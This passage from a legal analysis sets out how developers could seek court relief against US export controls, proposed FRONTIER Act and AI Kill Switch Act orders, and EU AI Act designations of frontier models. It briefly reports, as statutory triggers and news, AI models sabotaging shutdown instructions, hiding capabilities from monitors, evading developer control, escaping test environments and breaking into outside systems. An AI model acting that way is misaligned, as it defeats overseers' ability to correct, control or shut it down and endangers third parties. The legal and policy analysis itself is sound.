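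But a claim that an agency exceeded its authority is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. In 2020 the Department put Changji Esquel, a textile company, on the Entity List, which restricts the exports a foreign company can receive from the United States. The Department had concluded that the company's spinning mill in Xinjiang used forced labour, which Changji denied. Changji sought a preliminary injunction, arguing that the Department had violated the 2018 Act and its own regulations. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial of an injunction because the claim would probably fail. A plaintiff in Changji's position has to show that the agency broke a clear and specific statutory command, not just that it misread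 the statute.

Xiaomi and WuXi won injunctions against their placement on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies by showing how weak the Pentagon's evidence was. If the Commerce Department had acted under the export statute on the same evidence, neither company could have used the APA to challenge it.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department has already used this statute against AI models. On 12 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters the Department regularly sends to chip makers, which it does not publish, concern specific customers in China.

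Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even an employee working in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5.21 pm on a Friday. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

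According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the stated danger was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards. This essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same flaws.

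The letter came close to a capability determination because an official restricted two named models partly for what they could do. But the legal ground was the risk of diversion to foreign spies, and the Department did not find that either model had crossed a defined threshold.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weak points in the letter. The Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Department power over remote access, and this suggests that the Department does not have that power yet.

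These would be good arguments in an ordinary APA case, because a judge would decide for herself what "export" means. But to show that the Department acted beyond its authority, Anthropic would have needed to point to a clear prohibition that the Department had violated. Neither an agency's old advisory opinions nor a pending bill is such a prohibition.

A procedural claim might have been stronger. In a letter dated 18 June and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 of the Act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. If the statute plainly required that process before an interim control,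 skipping it would look like the breach of a clear command. But the Department relied on a provision about interim controls and would have argued that it could act before completing the process.

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind as AI advances cannot catch up. No section 705 stay was available, so Legion would have had to rely on an injunction. After *CASA*, an injunction would have protected only Legion, and perhaps Anthropic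 when it served Legion.

Lutnick eased the controls in a letter on 26 June and later withdrew them altogether, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. By mid-July, S&P Global was describing them as temporary. The withdrawal left Legion with little to ask a court for, and no court is known to have ruled on its claims.

During those weeks Anthropic had to negotiate without help from a judge. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his 26 June letter that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". That commitment may have been good for safety, but it also shows what an agency can obtain from a company while a restriction is in force and no court can suspend it.

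### A review provision that does not mention stays

Congress took away the usual APA remedies in the export statute. Its intent is less clear in 41 U.S.C. § 1327, which governs challenges to the Pentagon's supply-chain exclusions. The section sends those challenges to the D.C. Circuit, lists the grounds on which the judges may hold an exclusion unlawful, and makes their determination the only judicial remedy, but it does not mention stays. The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic a stay in April without deciding whether it had the power to grant one.

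The government can argue that section 1327 excludes stays because a stay is a remedy that comes before any determination. But the section is silent in the same way as the Communications Act was in *Scripps-Howard*, where the Supreme Court assumed that courts kept their power to grant stays. The argument that courts can grant a stay seems stronger, though a company that needs one urgently would have to win that argument and also meet the ordinary four-part test.

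### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for restricting dangerous models is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models.

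In a June letter, Obernolte and another sponsor, Scott Franklin, had asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received notice and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restriction. Section 8 requires the Secretary of Commerce to address each of those points.

The bill lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make or release certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

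"Imminent" is oddly defined to mean that the catastrophic *risk* is "present or impending", so the Secretary could argue that a model with a small but material chance of causing a disaster next year presents such a risk today. In the weedkiller case, by contrast, the judge asked about serious harm during the few months that a hearing would take.

Developer A could also argue from the definition of catastrophic risk. Its model can supposedly automate most AI research, but the definition does not list that ability as a danger. The Department would have to connect the ability to a listed danger, perhaps by predicting that the research will produce a model that escapes control. The wording may allow this, because the incident has to involve "a frontier model" and not necessarily the one under the order. But Developer A could attack each extra step in the prediction.

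The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot repeat it unless the facts are materially different.

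During that period, "no court shall have jurisdiction to review, enjoin, set aside, suspend, limit, or stay" the order. This list of verbs leaves no gap like the one in *Nken*, where the statute said only "enjoin", and it overrides the assumption in *Scripps-Howard*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office does not mention this bar. It says only that review would take place exclusively in the federal district court in Washington.

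The developer gets a hearing inside the Commerce Department instead of before a judge. It has 10 days to apply, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. He must share all the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The APA would not normally give a company this much so early. But the Secretary is reviewing his own order, since he either decides the case or appoints the officer who hears it.

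### Developer A's calendar

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Developer A without notice, and the company applies the same day for a hearing and for the order's withdrawal. The longest timetable the bill then allows is this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect, and Developer A makes both applications |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress the order and his reasons |
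| 14 | Deadline for his answer on withdrawal |
| 30 | Deadline for his decision after the hearing |
| 37 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 37 | If there is a final order, Developer A sues |
| 47 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 127 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 217 | The first renewal lapses |

Developer A should apply on the first day. If it waited until day 10, the Secretary could take until day 40 to decide, and the provisional order could run for the full 45 days. If it skipped the hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order shortly after day 10, which might get the company into court sooner. But he could also wait until day 45, and Developer A would have given up its chance to see his evidence.

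The Secretary has a strong reason to decide by day 45. If he does not, the provisional order lapses, and he can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer has asked for a hearing, he must also decide the matter before issuing a final order.

The bill sets a 10-day deadline for a court schedule but no deadline for the judgment. At the 200-day pace of Anthropic's expedited case, a suit filed on day 37 would end on day 237, by which time the Secretary would have had to renew the order twice. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point, and Developer A can challenge each renewal as a new final order. This is a real protection because models change quickly.

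Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order would also cover altered versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Developer A could not avoid the order by training such a successor, and the court would be less likely to end up ruling on a model that no longer mattered.

### An order that ends before a court can review it

Suppose instead that the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45 and never issues a final one. Under the bill, a court may review a provisional order only after a final order exists, so it seems that nobody could ask a judge whether the suspension was lawful.

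If Developer A's losses of $2 billion over four months build up evenly, those 45 days would cost it about $750 million. It could not recover the money, and it would have no ruling to discourage a second order. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that is already over because it is likely to recur and would always end before they could rule. That exception to mootness would not help here, because it cannot give a court jurisdiction that Congress has withheld.

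The ban on repeated orders also might not prevent a second one, because a new test result or a new version of the model could count as materially different facts. Even if the Secretary were wrong to treat them as materially different, the second provisional order would be as hard to review as the first.

Developer A might be able to get round this using subsection (l). Under that subsection, a federal action that restricts a model because of imminent catastrophic risk but does not follow section 8 is "unenforceable", and the developer can sue for an injunction. A second order on the same facts arguably fits that description. The government would answer that the bar on reviewing provisional orders has only one stated exception, for certain constitutional claims. The government's reading is more natural, because the drafters probably wrote subsection (l) with other agencies in mind, but the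 text does not settle the point.

The constitutional exception preserves only claims that section 8, or the "structure or authority of the Secretary", is unconstitutional. A claim that Congress had given the Secretary too much power would qualify. It is much less clear that a developer could use the exception to argue that the government had used a valid power to punish it for public criticism, the claim Judge Lin accepted in Anthropic's California case. The developer would cite *Webster* and say that Congress had not barred the claim clearly enough. The government would point to the words "no court". A sentence in the bill preserving every constitutional claim would remove the doubt.

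The problem is most serious in criminal cases. Wilfully violating a provisional order could bring 10 years in prison. If the order had lapsed and no final order had followed, the defendant might have no court in which to argue that it had been unlawful from the start. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a deportation order to prove a crime when the defendants had been denied any meaningful chance of judicial review. A judge would probably apply the same principle to section 8, whatever the bill provides.

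### Asking for a stay of a final order

Developer A can sue in the district court in Washington after a final order is issued, but suing does not suspend the order. The judge may "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" the order only if she "determines" that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

Under the four-part test, a judge normally has to predict whether the challenger will win, but section 8 appears to require her to decide that it has won before she can grant a stay. That would make a stay almost useless, because she could set the order aside at the same moment. A developer could argue that section 8 requires only a provisional determination on the evidence so far. *Starbucks* gives this reading a little support, since courts keep the traditional test unless Congress clearly replaces it, but the phrase "only if the court determines" is fairly clear.

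Either reading rules out a sliding scale, so Developer A could not offset a 40% chance of winning with proof of enormous losses. It might not need to prove irreparable harm. But the word "may" lets the judge refuse relief even if the company has shown that the order is unlawful, and she might well refuse if the danger were real. She could also grant a partial stay, because the clause lets her "limit" the order, but she would first have to find something unlawful in it.

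The government would have a much easier time getting an injunction. Under Section 8, if it shows that a developer has violated an order or is about to, the court "shall" issue an injunction or other order requiring compliance, even without proof of irreparable harm. Judges may still have some discretion. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), a wartime price-control law said that an injunction or other order "shall be granted" against violators, but the Supreme Court held that a court could decline to issue one against a company that had broken the law by honest mistake and corrected it. Section 8 is more explicit than that law about irreparable harm, though, and it forbids the judge in an enforcement case to reconsider whether a final order is valid.

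Section 8 would help developers in one respect, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* (Canary Institute, 2026) interprets this as Congress trying to regain some control from the executive branch, and notes that the bill does not explain how other agencies should work with Commerce in a crisis.

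That protection depends on the reason the official gives. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign spies would use the models, and a letter next year could cite the same risk. The Department would then avoid the hearing, the 45-day limit and the APA. If Congress wants the Department to act under section 8 instead, it could bar the use of export controls to cut off a model's users inside the United States.

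### A kill switch that a court could suspend

Representative Ted Lieu, who had also signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. He said the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). His bill leaves courts more power to intervene than the FRONTIER Act does.

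The Department of Homeland Security could act only after an incident outside testing, so a high test score would not be enough. Such an incident could be a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding what it can do from a monitoring system, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. The bill would also cover only companies that make the technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Developer A's unreleased model would therefore probably fall outside the bill, though the Department could change the definitions by rule.

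A company has 48 hours to ask the Department to reconsider an order, and the request does not suspend the order. If the Department does not answer within five days, the request is treated as denied. The company can seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not limit stays, so *Scripps-Howard* should apply, and the judges could suspend the order within days under the ordinary test. They might be reluctant to do so because the model would already have done something alarming by then.

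### Whether Congress may withhold interim relief

The leading case is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Congress let a Price Administrator set maximum prices to control inflation during the Second World War. A seller who objected to a price could file a protest with him and then go to a special Emergency Court of Appeals. No other lower court could consider whether the price was valid, and the special court could not suspend the price while the challenge was pending. Albert Yakus, who sold beef in Boston, ignored the procedure and charged more than the maximum. The court at his criminal trial did not let him argue that the price was unlawful.

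The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that nobody has a right to an interim injunction, even to prevent irreparable harm. Judges had always been able to refuse an injunction that would damage the public in ways no bond could repair. Congress, he wrote, could make that decision for them in advance as "guardian of the public interest of the nation in time of war". It could require sellers to obey a price while a court considered it, if the alternative was runaway inflation.

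Much of this would help the government defend section 8. No bond could cover a catastrophe, and the complete bar on stays would last 45 days, while the one in *Yakus* lasted the whole case. But Yakus could eventually have reached a court by filing a protest, and a developer whose provisional order lapses may never reach one. The price rules also let Yakus keep selling beef, while a provisional order can stop a developer from using its model.

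*Yakus* was also a wartime case, and in a 1978 concurrence in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States*, Justice Lewis Powell doubted that it would justify a similar limit in a peacetime pollution statute. Justice Wiley Rutledge had objected in *Yakus* that Congress may deny a court jurisdiction, but may not order it to enforce a rule while forbidding it to consider whether the rule is valid. Section 8 puts a court in nearly that position when the government seeks an injunction to enforce a provisional order.

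*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), a peacetime decision, is a better guide to how fast a hearing has to be. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The justices accepted closure without a prior hearing partly because officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the mine's owner could then go to court. Section 8 gives the Secretary 30 days to answer and allows court review afterwards only if he issues a final order.

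These cases suggest that courts would probably uphold a short bar on stays but might not uphold a bar on ever reviewing an order that has lapsed. No court is known to have considered either question for an AI model.

### How aviation handles emergency orders

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can already issue immediate orders that are subject to quick review. Under 49 U.S.C. § 44709, it can suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and an ordinary appeal automatically stays the order.

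If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review that declaration, and the Board has five days to decide. If it finds no emergency, the order is suspended during the appeal. Otherwise the Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. The losing side can then go to a court of appeals, which can suspend the order for good cause.

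The five-day review considers only whether the order can wait. This question is much narrower than whether the pilot broke the rules, and someone outside the FAA can answer it from a short file.

| Power | First outside review | Can a court suspend the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Any court willing to hear a constitutional or beyond-authority claim | Yes, by injunction on those grounds |
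| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | None for up to 45 days | No, except on some constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | District court in Washington | Only if it determines that the order is unlawful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | D.C. Circuit | Probably, under the ordinary test |
| FAA emergency order on a certificate | NTSB, within five days of a request | Yes, after the Board has ruled |

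The Kill Switch Act uses the same 48-hour and five-day periods as the aviation statute. But under the aviation statute, an agency other than the one that issued the order decides the appeal, while the bill makes the company appeal to the department that issued the order.

Aviation is an imperfect model. The NTSB has decades of experience with crashes and pilots, and no comparable body exists for AI. A dispute about a pilot usually concerns something that has already happened, while Developer A's case depends on a forecast. Even the aviation system can be slow when the danger lies in a product. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded until November 2020. A separate agency may also be less independent than it used to be. The Canary Institute noted that the Supreme Court had recently ended removal protections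 for agency officials, so a president who disliked an AI review board's decisions might be able to replace its members.

### Speed against a court check

Supporters of section 8 can argue that a judge would know little in the first week. The tests might be classified or unfinished, and a mistaken stay could let a developer publish weights that nobody can retrieve. After the hearing, the court would at least have a written finding, the developer's answers and the evidence the Secretary relied on. The bill also compares well with the letter Anthropic faced in June, whose restrictions lasted "until further notice". Anthropic itself said in its statement on the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was fair, clear and based on technical facts.

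The argument for letting courts intervene earlier is that the Secretary of Commerce might misuse the power. The Secretary is a political appointee who serves the president, and in 2026 another member of the same cabinet labelled an AI company a security risk during a dispute over contract terms. If no court can suspend an order for 45 days, the Secretary can use it to win concessions without ever intending to defend it. A developer planning to launch next week might concede a great deal to avoid a delay. The threat of an order could also be enough, and then there would be no finding to review later.

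A deadline limits the abuse, and 45 days is short for litigation. But it is half the time Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier takes to double, and a start-up with one model might not survive that long.

Congress could take a middle course between barring judicial relief for 45 days and allowing an ordinary motion immediately. It could borrow the narrow question from aviation and let the district court decide within five days whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for refusing to wait. The judge could read classified evidence privately. If she found no such basis, she could suspend the order for internal use and existing customers, while the ban on publishing weights stayed in place until the hearing. This proposal would sometimes allow use of a model that later proved dangerous, but limiting relief to uses the company can stop would reduce the harm.

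Two smaller changes would place almost no burden on the government. Congress could let a developer challenge a provisional order after it lapses, which would give the next Secretary a ruling to follow, though it would not release any model. Congress could also replace "determines" with "determines that the developer is likely to show" in the clause on stays of final orders. A judge could then grant a stay while still deciding the case, which is the only time a developer needs one.

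## Interim relief against a systemic-risk designation in the European Union

The European Union already has a statute of the kind that Congress is still considering. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can classify an AI model as posing "systemic risk", partly because of what it can do, which gives its developer extra legal duties. A developer that disagrees can sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg and ask them to suspend the decision while the case is pending. No AI developer appears to have done so yet. In the nearest precedents, Amazon and the owner of TikTok asked the courts to suspend decisions that put them under stricter rules for large platforms, and both lost.

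### How the Commission classifies a model

The rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, such a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

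The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (simple calculations). Ten thousand H100 processors, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Developers reserve computing capacity long before they train a model, so they usually know beforehand that it will exceed the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this as a reason for requiring early notice. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before anyone can test what the model does.

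According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic-risk classification or the developer learns that it will. With its notice, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

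The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Six months after a designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months to ask again, and by then it may have replaced the model.

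A designation of this kind is the EU's closest equivalent to a capability determination. Classification based on the computing threshold, by contrast, does not require an official to find that the model has any particular capability.

### Duties, dates and the first enforcement

Classification requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, but it doesn't take the model off the market. Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as the most extreme step available. Before taking it, the Commission may negotiate with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

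According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 law known as the Omnibus postponed many of the Act's other requirements but not those for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

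The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

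By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. That question matters to Developer A because so far only its own staff use its model.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Article 52, and there is no known court challenge to a classification.

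### The test for suspending an EU measure

Articles 278 and 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union govern suspension. EU courts presume that the Commission's decisions are lawful, so suing does not suspend them. The General Court hears the case first, and its president usually decides requests for suspension. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice.

The applicant must show a prima facie case and urgency. Where necessary, the judge also weighs the interests on both sides. The judge can consider these conditions in any order and refuse the request as soon as one of them fails.

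A prima facie case is easier to establish than the likelihood of success that US courts usually require. One argument that doesn't look unfounded is enough, and a complex legal question that needs a full examination will normally qualify. Developer A, with its 40% chance of winning, would probably meet this standard.

Urgency is much harder to prove. The applicant must show, with detailed documents, that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. In very urgent cases, the court's president can suspend a measure before hearing the other side, much as a US appeals court can issue an administrative stay.

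### ByteDance fails to show urgency

In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts how the largest platforms use data and treat rivals. ByteDance had until 6 March 2024 to comply. It sued and asked the General Court of the European Union to suspend some of the obligations. The court's president, Marc van der Woude, refused in *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024), deciding the request on urgency alone.

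One obligation was to give the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users. ByteDance said this would expose its business secrets. The president pointed out that the description would go to officials who had to keep it confidential, and that ByteDance would write the public summary itself. The harm was still hypothetical, because secrets could get out only if the Commission later made a decision that exposed them, and ByteDance could challenge that decision separately.

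ByteDance also argued that limits on combining users' data would keep it out of a new market while established companies took over that market. But the law let ByteDance combine the data if users agreed, and it had no evidence that they would refuse. It also gave the court almost no financial figures. It claimed that nobody could calculate its loss, yet it had supplied an estimate.

The General Court expedited ByteDance's case and dismissed it in July 2024, eight months after the company sued (Lawyers Week, *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance*).

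### Amazon shows urgency and still loses

In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online shop as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act. Amazon then had to offer recommendations that didn't rely on profiling and to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site. It asked the General Court to suspend both duties.

Within about three weeks the court temporarily suspended the designation, and in September its president ruled on the full request. He refused to suspend the duty on recommendations. Amazon also had to compile the archive, but it didn't have to publish it until the case was over.

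The Commission appealed. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), Vice-President Lars Bay Larsen of the Court of Justice of the European Union cancelled the suspension because the president had relied on a long submission from Amazon without letting the Commission answer it. Larsen then decided the request himself.

Bay Larsen agreed with Amazon on the first two conditions. Amazon's claim that the archive violated its rights to privacy and to run a business raised a serious question with no clear precedent. The harm was irreparable because nobody could work out which customers, competitors or analysts had read the archive, or what each had gained from it.

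He refused the suspension on the balance of interests:

- A final victory would still be useful to Amazon, because it could take the archive down and keep its later campaigns private.
- The archive did not threaten Amazon's survival. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue.
- A suspension could delay the law's full effect for several years and let an online environment that threatened fundamental rights "persist and develop".
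- Amazon's competitors would have to obey a rule that Amazon did not, so a suspension would not simply preserve the status quo.

The third point shows that Bay Larsen demanded much more of Amazon than of the Commission. Amazon had to prove irreparable harm, while for the Commission it was enough that a suspension would delay the law's aims, and it had not claimed that they would be permanently defeated. He also declined to question the legislature's view that very large platforms pose special risks, a passage the Commission would surely quote in a case about AI.

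In US law after *CASA*, relief normally covers only the company that sued, and its rivals have to file their own suits. The EU courts in Luxembourg, by contrast, could treat the head start that Developer A would gain from a suspension as a reason to refuse it.

Amazon benefited from the delay. The publication duty would have started in late August 2023, and Amazon avoided it for about seven months before losing interim relief. The General Court dismissed the main case in November 2025, more than two years after Amazon filed it.

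The Digital Services Act, the law in Amazon's case, now covers an AI developer directly. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it had 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The designation depends on the number of users and not on what the model can do. The deadline for compliance is January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

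### Why lost money counts for less in Luxembourg

EU judges normally treat financial loss as harm that a later payment can repair, because Articles 268 and 340 of the Treaty let a company sue EU institutions for compensation. In the United States, the government's immunity often makes a developer's financial loss irreparable.

The two orders recognise several exceptions. A company can rely on a financial loss that would threaten its survival before the final judgment, a financial loss that would reduce its market share substantially for a company of its size, or a loss that nobody could calculate. A company that relies on lost market share must also show that structural or legal obstacles would stop it from winning back a large part of that share.

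Developer A's losses would therefore fare differently in the two systems:

| Developer A's evidence | US court | EU court |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion in lost sales | Probably irreparable | Probably reparable through damages |
| Customers have moved to a rival | Irreparable if they are likely to stay away | Irreparable only if an obstacle would keep the company from winning them back |
| Lost research time | Arguably irreparable | Arguably irreparable if nobody can put a price on it |
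| A later claim for money might fail | Helps Developer A | Does not help by itself |

The systems conflict most directly in the last row. In the US eviction case, doubt about whether landlords would ever recover their rent counted in their favour. Bay Larsen held that uncertainty about a future damages claim does not make a loss irreparable, because such uncertainty is always present at this stage and a judge who has to rule quickly cannot also try the damages claim.

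It makes sense to require more than doubt about compensation, because otherwise almost every company could show urgency and suspension would no longer be exceptional. Some US judges avoid the same result by requiring a large loss.

But the EU rule relies on damages, which companies rarely recover in full. A company that wins its case gets damages only if it also shows that the institution committed a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to protect it, and that the breach caused the loss. Where the Commission has wide discretion, as it probably would in judging an AI model's risks, the company must show that it gravely and obviously exceeded its powers. An honest mistake in a difficult forecast would probably not meet this test.

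In 2001 the Commission blocked the takeover of Legrand by its competitor Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment. The General Court annulled the decision the next year, and Schneider claimed about €1.66 billion in damages. In 2009 the Court of Justice let it recover only some of the costs of taking part in a second merger review.

Suppose one in ten developers that overturned a Commission decision also won full damages. A developer in Developer A's position, with a $2 billion loss, would then recover an average of $200 million after winning its case, but an EU judge would still consider the whole loss reparable.

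This also changes what evidence a developer should submit. Precise figures help in Washington because they show that the loss is real and large. In Luxembourg, the company needs figures to show that the loss is serious, but an exact total suggests that damages could cover it. ByteDance supplied too few figures to satisfy the court, and its estimate weakened its claim that nobody could calculate the loss. Developer A should estimate the cost of what it can measure, such as idle processors, and explain separately why it cannot put a value on the research its staff were unable to do.

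Unlike the US judge in WuXi's case, EU judges weigh a company's loss against its size and turnover, and sometimes against the resources of its whole corporate group. A start-up with one model could show that it might not survive the loss, but the largest AI developers would find this almost impossible to show.

### What a developer could ask the court to suspend

A request to suspend only the designation would probably fail because the immediate harm, the cost of testing and paperwork, would be financial. If the developer argued that the designation might lead to a recall, the judge could answer, as in ByteDance's case, that a recall would be a separate decision, which the developer could challenge at that point.

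A model that meets the computing threshold is presumed under the Act to pose systemic risk. Suppose Developer A argues that its model poses no such risk and the Commission rejects the argument. Suspending the rejection might change nothing, because the presumption would still apply. EU judges generally refuse to suspend a purely negative decision for that reason. Developer A would have to ask for a different interim measure under Article 279, such as permission to postpone some of the duties until judgment.

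An order to withdraw the model from the EU market would give Developer A a much stronger case for urgency. The Act calls such an order a request, but a developer that ignored it would risk a fine, so the courts would probably treat it as a decision they can suspend.

The balance of interests would then depend partly on how long the main case takes. One reason Amazon lost was that a final victory would still have been worth something. A developer that had to wait more than two years, as Amazon did, could argue that a victory would only let it sell an obsolete model. That argument would be weaker if the court offered the eight-month schedule that ByteDance had.

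The same reasoning would count against any request to publish the model's weights, because the Commission could not retrieve them if it won. Developer A would do better to offer a version of Amazon's original compromise, under which it would complete every test and give the results to the AI Office but keep serving its existing European customers until the judgment.
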